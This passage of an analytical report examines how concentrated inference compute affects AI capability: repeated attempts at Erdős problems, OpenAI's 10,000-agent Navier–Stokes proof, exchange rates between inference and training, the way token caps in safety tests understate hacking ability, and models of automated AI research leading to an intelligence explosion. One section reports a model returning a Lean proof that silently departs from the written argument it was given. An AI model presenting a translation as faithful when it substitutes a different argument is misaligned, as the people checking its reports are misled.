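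The successful attempts in the table cost about $4,600, or 2% of the total, and nearly all the rest went to failed attempts. Epoch AI made two to five attempts at each of 56 of the unsolved problems, and all 172 attempts failed. If GPT-6 Astra had averaged a 2% chance of success on those attempts, the chance of all 172 failing would have been only 3%.

The results resemble the hypothetical benchmark described earlier in this report, where the chance of success on most problems was close to 0 or 1. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems on every attempt, three on some attempts, and the rest on none. More attempts might still solve a few of the rest, because a model with a one-in-three chance of solving a problem will fail three times in a row about 30% of the time.

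The three problems solved in only some attempts give a little evidence about whether money or luck mattered more. The first attempt at problem 548 failed with a real budget of about $550, and a later one succeeded for $363, so the difference came from chance or the changed setup rather than a larger budget. Problem 571 cost $617, more than the first attempt could spend, and the second disproof of problem 1 took 84 hours, longer than the original limit allowed.

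Repeated attempts at the same problem also produced some different arguments. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think that the six disproofs of problem 74 use three distinct arguments, that the four proofs of problem 126 also use three, and that the two disproofs of problem 1 are essentially the same.

These figures don't show how success depends on budget, because budgets and setups varied at the same time and Epoch AI tried some problems more often than others. Adamczewski and Bloom say they would welcome a systematic study that varies the budget per attempt and the number of attempts.

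The scores may also understate the model's mathematical ability, because it had to write everything in Lean and could find a proof but run out of money while translating it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Most of the extra length came from a deep known result that nobody had formalised yet.

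By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. Twelve problems that GPT-6 Astra had failed to solve in $220,000 of attempts were therefore solved within about two months. A better model, a larger budget or human insight could each explain this, and outsiders can't easily tell which, because AI companies disclose little about how they get such results.

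### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. A $1 million Millennium Prize Problem about them asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can. In the proof, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a spiralling vortex that shrinks and speeds up without limit while its total energy stays finite.

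The effort began on 1 September, after OpenAI heard rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems. It set a new internal model, still in training, to work on all the open ones. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes Noam Brown as saying, "We didn't expect it to solve any," and reports that the effort grew from about 100 agents to as many as 10,000. The agents finished the proof about 88 hours after the start, having written about 130 billion output tokens and sent one another 2.7 million messages. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write and check a Lean version.

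If 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, each wrote 13 million tokens, or about 41 a second, and sent a message about every 20 minutes. One agent working at that pace would need 100 years to write as much as all of them did together. The real pace was probably faster, because fewer agents were running at the start. If an average of 5,000 were running, each wrote about 82 tokens a second, and one agent would need about 50 years.

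The run also puts an upper limit on the serial depth of this problem, at least for this model. The chain of dependent steps that led to the proof fitted into 88 hours, which allows at most 13 million tokens in a row at 41 tokens a second, or 26 million at 82. The model wrote the other 99.99% of the tokens in parallel with that chain. Some found the steps in it, and many probably explored ideas that led nowhere.

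A much smaller team of nearly 100 agents had already proved that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can also break down, in this case with no outside force. They worked for about 50 hours, or about 5,000 agent-hours, compared with up to 880,000 for Navier–Stokes.

OpenAI hasn't published an exact cost. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated it at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) calculated that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same prices, the 130 billion used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. These two calculations leave out input tokens, and the internal model may cost more or less to run than GPT-6 Astra.

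At the same prices, the $300 limit in the Erdős test buys at most 6 million output tokens. The Navier–Stokes run used more than 20,000 times as many.

### How much did the scale matter?

OpenAI did not run the problem with fewer agents or a weaker model for comparison, so it has not measured how much either the scale or the model contributed. Understanding AI reports that Brown had no evidence that 10,000 agents were necessary and said 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI hadn't tested this because running thousands of agents is so expensive. He gave the multi-agent approach less than 10% of the credit and the model most of the rest.

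Ord estimated a λ of 0.5 to 0.7 for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol. If that range applied to this model and this problem, 1,000 agents would have taken about 12 to 18 days instead of less than four, but used between a third and a half as much compute. This assumes that the smaller team would eventually have found the same proof.

Brown's view fits the Erdős results. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and older models solved none, and most of the extra money spent on GPT-6 Astra produced nothing. But a difference of two solutions is small, and Brown is judging his own company's model.

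OpenAI also changed several things during the run. Its researchers gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents, with some trying to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others that they can break down. After the Euler result, they moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler solution in their prompts. They switched to a further-trained version of the model when it became available. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful findings from each group and pass them to the others, including the group that found the proof.

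The proof also used an existing mathematical idea. Quanta Magazine reports that it relied heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who build a breakdown from an infinite sequence of well-behaved layers. Their constructions didn't meet the prize conditions because the force wasn't smooth, and the remaining step was to make it smooth. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes the proof as the joint work of mathematicians and AI models.

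The rumours that prompted the effort were about two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. They had spent most of a year on related problems using several AI models, including OpenAI's, and released a forced version of the Euler result hours before OpenAI's announcement. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had benefited from their unpublished drafts, which they kept in Codex.

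OpenAI acknowledged that the pair's forced Euler result came first but denied that its researchers or agents had seen their work. It initially said it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. It later said an internal investigation had confirmed that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

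The dispute matters for estimating returns to compute because knowing where to search can replace much of the search. Even a rumour that a solution exists may have helped OpenAI decide to spend millions of dollars on the problem. In the Nikodym set experiments, AlphaEvolve improved immediately when its users told it that a better result was possible.

The run is also a single success from a larger set of attempts. About 170 billion of the 300 billion tokens went to other problems, and the Euler result is the only solution OpenAI announced from these attempts. OpenAI moved agents away from the other prize problems partway through, so this doesn't show that the same effort would have failed on them. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao on the general problem with such evidence: "Successes are announced and failures are not."

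### Does the proof hold up?

Lean has checked that the theorem follows from its definitions, but the Lean proof differs from the written one. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the two. One lemma in OpenAI's paper bounds the derivatives of a function using four additional derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean version needs five. Elsewhere, the Lean proof establishes a different bound by a different argument.

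A model can produce such a mismatch because its translation counts as a success whenever Lean accepts it, even if it doesn't follow the original argument. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1).

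They claim only that the Lean check doesn't show OpenAI's written proof is right, not that the proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The run therefore probably solved the problem, but mathematicians still have to check the written proof, because that is what they would learn the argument from.

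The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that it would not rush its review. Its rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to be generally accepted by mathematicians. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

The version of the problem with no outside force is still unsettled. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming that a fluid can break down in that case too. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reported five days later that they hadn't yet released a numerical file the proof depends on.

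## How big a jump could a sudden surge of compute buy?

Suppose a developer normally uses an amount *c* of inference compute on a hard problem, then one day uses 1,000*c* with the same model. Researchers estimate the gain with an exchange rate, which gives the extra training compute that would have improved performance as much as the extra inference did. On that view, the surge gives the developer early but expensive access to the performance of a model that nobody has trained yet.

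### What inference is worth in training compute

*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) collected evidence on five techniques, including repeated sampling and game search, and estimated how much extra inference a model like GPT-4 would need to match one trained with more compute. The table's last column applies the paper's ranges to a thousandfold surge, assuming that the trade-off between training and inference compute is constant across each range.

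| Kind of task | Extra inference | Training compute it replaces | Value of a thousandfold surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times | about 10 times the training |
| Step-by-step reasoning, or tasks that split into easier ones | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times | about 100 times the training |
| Answers that are cheap to check, with many parallel attempts | 100,000 to a million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times | about 30 to 250 times the training |

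On most language tasks, at least 90% of the surge would be wasted. The bottom row shows only a slightly larger gain than the middle one at this scale, but in that case the developer could increase compute another thousandfold and still benefit. Villalobos and Atkinson had little confidence in that row because they extrapolated it from programming contest data to twice the range the data covered. On an easier mathematics benchmark, extra attempts eventually stopped helping.

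These estimates predate reasoning models. MIRI published a newer one in August 2026, written by a fellow in a personal capacity. On GPQA, models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens to reach 70%, while models trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. The post gives the gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but its token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both figures fall within the 2023 range. The comparison is rough because it groups models that also differ in age and training method.

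Tokens also aren't quite the same as compute. Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb is that compute per inference grows with the square root of training compute, so the larger models would use about three times as much per token. The smaller models would then need only about 4.5 times the compute of the larger ones to match them.

In every release period that the MIRI fellow examined, scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens, and the runs that used the most tokens usually didn't score highest. The number of tokens at which scores level off has generally increased over time.

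A formula in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) shows why a limit exists. It adds a term for repeated sampling to a standard law for a model's loss, which measures its prediction errors:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β* + *G*/*k*^*γ*

Here *N* is the number of weights, *D* the number of training tokens and *k* the number of samples, and the other letters are constants. A surge of compute used on the same model does not change *N* or *D*, so it can shrink only the last term. If *γ* were ½, a thousand times as many samples would cut that term by a factor of about 32. The other three terms set a minimum that only more training can lower.

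A surge's value also depends on how hard the task is. In the simplified mathematical model of *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), extra inference beats extra training when the judge that picks among the answers is good and the task is easy enough, and the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. The MIRI fellow compared two open models released on the same day, one trained with nine times the compute of the other. On SciCode, a hard scientific programming benchmark, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token. The smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which is easier. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that on hard problems a surge helps developers most if they already have a strong model.

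### A thousandfold surge, measured in years

Ord cites an estimate that the compute used to pre-train language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. At that pace, one order of magnitude takes 1.4 years. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the February version of Ord's paper on the subject, gives a rule of thumb for combining the two kinds of compute:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference

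A tenfold increase in inference compute is then equivalent to 0.7 orders of magnitude more training compute, or one year of growth. A thousandfold surge is equivalent to 2.1 orders of magnitude, or about 130 times the training compute, which takes three years of growth. By the table's figures, the thousandfold surge would instead be equivalent to about 1.4 years of growth on most language tasks and about three years on step-by-step reasoning.

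These figures are illustrative and could be too high or too low. Ord thinks pre-training compute has grown more slowly since 2024. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year. If training compute grew at that rate, the same surge would be worth four years instead of three. But developers also find better training methods. If we assume these tripled the effect of each unit of compute every year, the surge would be worth less than two years.

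The gain also depends on the starting point. Villalobos and Atkinson measured gains from models that answered almost immediately, whereas a current reasoning model may already use much of its useful budget at *c*. An average exchange rate is also a poor guide to the gain on any one problem.

The developer could also use the surge to save time. With a team of agents 1,000 times as large and a λ of 0.6, a one-year project would take about six days, provided little of the work has to happen in sequence.

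### How long would the lead last?

A rival with a similar model and enough chips could match the surge as soon as it learned that the effort was worthwhile. Other rivals have to wait until the same result costs less. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In one of its examples, scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December. The newer model's tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold.

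The table shows how long it would take for a 1,000*c* result to come within reach of a rival with a smaller budget.

| What the rival can spend | Costs fall fivefold a year | Costs fall tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| *c* | 4.3 years | 3 years |
| 10*c* | 2.9 years | 2 years |
| 100*c* | 1.4 years | 1 year |
| 1,000*c* | no wait | no wait |

Most of the lead is therefore over people with ordinary budgets. A well-funded competitor would be perhaps a year behind.

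Estimates of the fall in cost vary widely. The MIRI fellow calculated that the cost of running a collection of benchmarks fell by a median of 73-fold a year. At that rate, the result would come down to *c* in about 19 months. But Epoch AI warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well on benchmarks, and that models below some size may not be capable of strong general abilities. Costs may fall more slowly for problems like those that only the largest efforts have solved.

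### Does expensive inference soften the arrival of human-level AI?

The chips that train a frontier model can afterwards run many copies of it. Ord cites an estimate of "millions" by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. If a system needed 1,000 times the usual inference compute to match a pre-trained model's capability, the same chips could initially run only thousands of copies instead of millions.

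The system's labour might also cost more than a person's. Suppose an hour of human-level work cost $500 in compute at first. Few employers would pay that, so governments and safety researchers could study the system before it changed the economy. Ord makes this argument in both versions of his paper. Epoch AI replies that the high cost wouldn't last. If it fell tenfold a year, the hour would cost $50 after one year and $5 after two.

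Some writers on AI forecasting think reasoning models will slow takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. They argue that developers will no longer have a million cheap copies of a new model on the day training ends, and that developers can preview the next model's abilities by giving the current one 100 times the compute. Others reply that this makes takeoff more gradual, not slower.

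Under the rule of thumb, a capability that would be available at an ordinary budget in 2030 would appear at 10*c* in 2029, at 100*c* in 2028 and at 1,000*c* in 2027. It would arrive over three years instead of all at once, but no stage would come later than it otherwise would have. The early stages give warning only if someone pays for them and makes the results public. Villalobos and Atkinson expected companies to have high-inference versions of their models that were substantially more capable than the ones they offered at scale.

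Ord softened his claim about regulation between February and October 2025. Several laws use training compute to decide which models need oversight. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶. In both versions of his argument, Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that performs like a 10²⁷ model when it uses 10,000 times as much inference. In February he wrote that this threatened to break the whole approach, but in October he wrote only that it complicates it, because the most capable models will probably still be those with the most training compute, which also benefit from inference.

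The plateaus in the MIRI data support the later version, because they suggest that a 10²⁴ model would stop improving well before it matched a 10²⁷ model. But the plateaus are averages over benchmarks, and Ord is mostly worried about a few important tasks on which someone might spend 100,000 times the usual compute.

He similarly revised his argument about stolen models. In February he argued that theft matters less when running the model is the main expense. In the October version he added that a thief who wants only a few answers, such as information about biological weapons, could afford the inference, and that more models would then be good enough for this.

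### Problems that need solving only once

The argument from cost works for labour that has to be bought again every day, but it is much weaker for a problem that needs solving only once. A proof, a faster algorithm or a flaw in widely used software may take 1,000*c* to find and almost nothing to use afterwards, so it doesn't matter that the developer could afford only one such effort. A surge helps most when answers are easy to check, and Villalobos and Atkinson name hacking and chip design as economically important tasks where that may be the case.

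A moderate gain in capability can also carry a system past a threshold. Suppose a developer has a list of problems and a perfect checker. The chance of solving each problem at budget *c* ranges from one in a million to certainty, spread so that each tenfold step contains equally many problems. If the developer spends the surge on independent attempts, it solves the following shares:

| Budget per problem | Problems solved |
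|---|---|
| *c* | 7% |
| 10*c* | 21% |
| 100*c* | 38% |
| 1,000*c* | 54% |

Each tenfold step adds about 16 percentage points, which looks like ordinary diminishing returns. But for a problem with a 1% chance of being solved at *c*, the surge makes success nearly certain. Gains on real lists of problems may be smaller, since GPT-6 Astra's chance on most of the Erdős problems seems to have been close to zero.

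*Complexity no Bar to AI* argues more broadly that diminishing returns don't imply small consequences. It responds to the writer Ramez Naam, who argued that real problems get harder so quickly that more intelligence or computing power would bring only modest gains. The essay points out that a small advantage can decide a contest, and that repeated contests magnify it. A chess program that wins 94% of its games against the best human player would win 99.8% of five-game matches.

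The Hex experiments described earlier fit this argument. Doubling the search was worth about 130 rating points, so a thousandfold surge, or about ten doublings, would be worth about 1,300, enough to win nearly every game. This assumes that the opponent doesn't surge as well and that neither side is near perfect play. Such an advantage also matters less where nobody is competing, as in proving a theorem, than in looking for software flaws, where a slightly faster search may find a flaw before the defenders do.

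A surge can also begin quickly, because the chips already exist. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute between July and September 2026, or about $109 million a day. A thousand times the $300 limit in the Erdős test is $300,000, which Anthropic would spend in about four minutes at that rate. A full day's spending would cover about 360,000 times the limit. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort grew from about 100 agents to as many as 10,000 within days, which shows that a laboratory can move compute this quickly.

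Diverting compute to one problem leaves other demand unmet, since Epoch AI finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Over a few minutes or hours, that loss is small. A developer would more likely hold back because the model's gains had levelled off or because nobody could check the answers.

Better methods could also make a surge more sudden. Ord notes that getting past a plateau takes substantial research and engineering. If a laboratory found a way past one, all the chips it already owned would immediately become more useful for hard problems, and it could move through 10*c*, 100*c* and 1,000*c* in a few weeks instead of gradually.

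### What a small test misses

Safety tests usually give a model a fixed budget, which can hide what it could do with more compute. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, studied this effect with the security company Irregular. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models succeeded at hacking tasks more often when they had larger token budgets.

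A token cap affects the longest tasks most, because they need the most tokens. "The Last Ones" is a simulated network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. AISI found that no model could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Under a lower cap, every model would have failed, including those capable of completing it.

The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives figures for other tasks:

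- In cybersecurity, models solved about 8% of tasks only with more than 10 million tokens, and some tasks took 50 million. The newest models scored higher still with budgets above 100 million.
- In software engineering, success rates rose by about 25% as the budget grew from one million tokens to ten million.
- On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was about 22%, and it came from budgets of up to five million.

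AISI reported that larger budgets also made progress between models look faster. This could be because newer models can make good use of more tokens than older ones, so a low cap understates their ability more.

A small token budget doesn't always lower a model's measured performance much. AISI's May 2026 estimates of the longest hacking tasks models can complete used a cap of 2.5 million tokens, a twelfth of what "The Last Ones" required. But AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks, which take people up to 12 hours. The tasks were therefore too short to show how much a larger budget would help those two models.

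A laboratory can afford to test with large token budgets, but outsiders would find it harder. If every token were billed at GPT-6 Astra's output price, running 100 tasks would cost $12,500 at 2.5 million tokens each and $500,000 at 100 million tokens each. Testers could run only the hardest tasks at the high budget, or predict the results from success rates at a lower one. Such predictions can fail because the curve of success rate against budget may change slope once only the hardest problems remain. The Navier–Stokes run used 1,300 times as many output tokens as AISI's 100 million, so even an expensive test would leave a wide range of budgets untested.

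Evaluators can also use extra inference to anticipate abilities that will later be available at scale, as Villalobos and Atkinson suggested in 2023. By the rule of thumb, a tenfold budget would show those abilities about a year early. Ord recommends that regulators judge models by their abilities with a large inference budget. He notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires developers to account for inference compute.

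## How many AI researchers can usefully work on AI research at once?

Concentrated compute could matter most in AI research, because each success improves the systems that do the next round of research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI has enough inference compute to write about 10 trillion tokens a day. On one benchmark of AI research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that counts as one researcher's working day, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while the leading AI companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that a system as good as a top researcher would take about as much compute to run as today's models do.

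Their paper's title refers to the possibility that AI would then make years of progress in months or less. Whether that happens depends partly on how many of these researchers could usefully work at once.

### The standard model

Forecasters usually borrow a model from the economics of growth. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, for example how much work a model does per unit of compute. Let *E* be the research effort, meaning the number of researchers adjusted for how good they are. Then

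growth rate of *A* = *c* · *E*^λ / *A*^β

where *c* is a constant. λ is the same exponent as for teams of agents, and β sets how much harder improvements get to find. If β is 1, the same researchers improve the software half as fast, in percentage terms, each time its quality doubles.

Once AI does all the research, *E* depends on *A*. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so effort grows in proportion to quality. With a new constant *k*, the formula becomes

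growth rate of *A* = *k* · *A*^(λ − β)

Each improvement speeds up the next one if λ is greater than β, but progress slows down if λ is smaller. Researchers often combine the two exponents into one number, *r* = λ/β, so progress accelerates when *r* is above 1.

Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, the averages of estimates for three areas of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). The table compares them with a case that has the same β but a λ of 0.6, the middle of Ord's range for agent teams. Both cases start from a recent estimate that software improvements double training efficiency every 4.5 months.

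| | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | λ = 0.60, β = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Fifth doubling | 1.5 months | 14 months |
| Ninth doubling | 16 days | 3.6 years |
| All nine doublings | 17 months | 13.6 years |

By the end of the first case, software improves more than ten times as fast as it did at the start, so a year's progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. About seven weeks later, the formula gives infinite quality, which is impossible. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such models break down when effort grows without limit. In the second case, AI still improves AI, but each doubling takes a third longer than the one before.

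### A ceiling on useful researchers

The standard model doesn't limit how many researchers can work at once, so it implies that enough of them could make any amount of progress in ten minutes. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, calls this implausible. No number of engineers joining a robot factory today could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

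Two research teams that do the same work make hardly more progress than one, even though two identical factories make twice as many robots, because a second paper describing the same algorithm adds almost nothing. More researchers therefore help only as far as someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. Trammell calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology" and counts Anthropic's agent teams as an example. This technology limits how many researchers can contribute at any moment, and raising that limit is itself a research problem.

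He distinguishes three cases:

- If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the number of researchers, the standard model's result holds.
- If the ceiling rises more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, though more slowly.
- If the ceiling rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate won't keep rising.

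The next table gives illustrative numbers for these cases, based on Chan and colleagues' λ and β and on the assumption that the laboratory always has at least as many AI researchers as the ceiling allows.

| Each time software quality doubles, the ceiling rises | The next doubling takes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 76% as long | explosion, as in the standard model |
| 1.8 times | 88% as long | slower explosion |
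| 1.65 times | just as long | steady exponential growth |
| not at all | twice as long | progress slows down |

Past research provides little evidence for choosing a row. Trammell thinks it has usually been limited by the number of researchers rather than by ways to coordinate them, so the ceiling has rarely mattered. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT cheaper to train, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time.

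### Waiting for experiments

Trammell gives two reasons why AI research has a ceiling. One is the serial depth of experiments. With more chips, a laboratory can run more experiments in parallel, but it needs better technology, such as faster chips, to shorten any one of them.

According to Chan and colleagues, frontier training runs can take three months or more. In their accelerating case, the ninth doubling of software quality takes 16 days, so several doublings would have to happen before one such run finished. They mention that developers can get around this by continuing to improve a model after its main training, or by using more efficient methods that shorten the training needed to reach a given level of performance. It is unclear how far either approach can go.

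The number of researchers who can usefully work at once depends largely on whether improvements build on one another. Suppose each improvement takes three week-long rounds of experiments, each round designed from the results of the last. A thousand teams could find a thousand unrelated improvements in three weeks, but if each improvement needs the previous one, the thousandth would arrive after about 58 years.

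Researchers can't avoid the problem by running every possible experiment at once, because there are too many. Trammell calculates that even if each of a model's 10 trillion weights could take only two values, storing every possible version of the model would need a structure so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Researchers therefore have to choose what to try, and they choose better after seeing earlier results.

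Experiments also need their own chips. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of the contribution to AI research and researchers for one-third. If AI multiplies the researchers while the compute for experiments stays fixed, *r* falls to a third of its estimated value. Chan and colleagues report central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the three areas, which would fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, and progress would not accelerate. The two-thirds share is a guess based on how laboratories divide their spending. Compute would matter less if researchers learned to predict from small experiments what will work in large ones.

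The other reason is coordination. A million researchers have to make plans that don't overlap, learn from one another's results, move to the most promising directions and fit their findings together. Even the small agent teams described earlier repeated work and lost information in handoffs.

### Does doubling the researchers more than double the speed?

Chan and colleagues' λ of 1.40 means that doubling research effort makes progress 2.6 times as fast at a given level of software. Others use lower values. The writer Ramez Naam describes a model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) in which twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, which is a λ of 1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 0.75 for technology across the whole economy, with a β of 2.4. It adds that AI researchers might do the most divisible tasks first, so λ would fall as their number grew.

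| Estimate | λ | Speed with twice the researchers | Speed with 10,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 1.40 | 2.6 | 400,000 |
| Eth and Davidson | 1 | 2 | 10,000 |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 0.75 | 1.7 | 1,000 |
| Ord, for agent teams | 0.5 to 0.7 | 1.4 to 1.6 | 100 to 630 |

Going from 2,000 human researchers to 20 million AI researchers would be a 10,000-fold increase. Even at Ord's lowest value of λ, a year's progress would then take less than four days, which is far shorter than one frontier training run. The formula therefore needs a ceiling to hold over that range, whichever λ is right.

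A λ above 1 is hard to justify for copies of one model. A growing human team can hire specialists, and people with different ideas may achieve more together than apart. But copies share the same habits, and a copy that repeats another's experiment adds nothing. Chan and colleagues themselves list duplicated effort and the difficulty of working in parallel among the causes of diminishing returns.

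Their figure is an empirical estimate. Ho and Whitfill counted published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language modelling as a stand-in for research effort, and compared the counts with how fast each field's algorithms improved. Compute also grew quickly in those years, and Chan and colleagues warn that the estimates may credit researchers with progress that came from more chips. Other errors could mean the true value is higher than estimated. For instance, language models borrowed ideas from computer vision, and a count of language papers misses that work. The 90% ranges for *r* in the three fields are wide, at 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2.

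Data like these also constrain the ratio of λ to β more than λ itself. Ho and Whitfill show that if software has improved at a constant rate, *r* is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. An *r* of 1.4 fits a λ of 1.4 with a β of 1, but it fits a λ of 0.6 with a β of 0.43 equally well. Progress accelerates with either pair, but with the second, the pace takes about three years to rise tenfold instead of a year and a half, and software has to become a million times better in that time instead of about 360 times.

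An intelligence explosion in the standard model therefore requires AI researchers to work in parallel about as well as the people whose record was used to estimate β, but it doesn't require a λ above 1. If AI researchers do much worse, the slowing case in the first table is the better guide.

### What scores say about research

Naam argues that returns in experiments with agent teams are far weaker than in any of these models. He grants that more agents solve many problems sooner, but finds that their ability to solve harder problems grows logarithmically or more slowly with the number of agents. Returns can also follow a power law, which grows faster than a logarithm, but gains are still small if the exponent is small. Doubling the output takes four times the input with an exponent of 0.5 and 1,024 times with an exponent of 0.1.

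A benchmark score is a poor measure of λ, though. Suppose a team's score rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in the work it does, and the work it does in a fixed time grows as the number of agents to the power λ. Using ten times as many agents then adds 6 points if λ is 0.6 and 14 points if λ is 1.4. The score grows logarithmically with the number of agents in both cases, but in the standard model the lower value could mean slowing progress and the higher one an explosion. Timing teams of different sizes would show which value applies, and speed is the benefit that Naam accepts.

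His argument about breakthroughs is stronger. He expects that self-sustaining progress would need new concepts, and doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would find them repeatedly. If AI improves mainly through many small findings that researchers can test, a faster team reaches the next, more capable model sooner, a point Understanding AI makes about AI research in particular. If progress instead depends on ideas that the current model is very unlikely to have, extra copies add little, for the same reason that extra samples add little on a problem far beyond a model's ability.

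### 124 times the tokens

Naam also cites OpenAI, where tokens per researcher rose 124-fold but experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If experiments grow as a power of tokens, the exponent is about 0.1. The source is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Its text gives neither number, so Naam probably took them from the charts. The text does report that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026 and that the rise accompanied heavier use of coding agents.

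The main problem with the comparison is that agent use started from almost nothing. At the beginning of 2026, the median researcher used agents only modestly, and until June agents ran for less total time than OpenAI's researchers worked. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 working days for every human working day. If an agent's day counted as much as a person's, total effort per researcher would have risen about fourfold rather than 124-fold, and the exponent would be about 0.33, or higher if an agent's day counted for less.

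Other explanations are possible too:

- Experiments need chips, and writing more tokens doesn't provide them.
- Much of the agents' output went into code, technical help and watching over runs that people had already started.
- People still had to steer. Over the previous six months, researchers had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.
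- The experiments may have become larger or better designed, which a count doesn't show.

In the other direction, OpenAI notes that its compute grew significantly, so some of the 1.6-fold rise may not be due to agents. The figures are good evidence that tokens bring small returns when people direct the research and chips are scarce, but they don't measure λ for agents that run the whole process.

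Naam estimates more broadly, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, that the feedback from AI into AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, though he says that he could be wrong and that the field needs better data. A later post, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than prominent forecasts had implied. This slower growth is a reason to doubt that an agent's working day is worth as much as a researcher's.

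### More copies, or better ones

Trammell accepts that AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. Copies start with the same weights and context, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of education. He thinks this could cause a large one-time increase in how many can work together, though the number would still be finite. Sharing everything also has a drawback. He suggests that one Einstein and one Bohr may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins would have.

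Cooperative training may raise λ further. Understanding AI also suggests that teams doing AI research might get in one another's way less than Ord's range implies, though nobody has measured this. Its reasoning is that AI research consists of long tasks with checkable progress, where teams have helped most.

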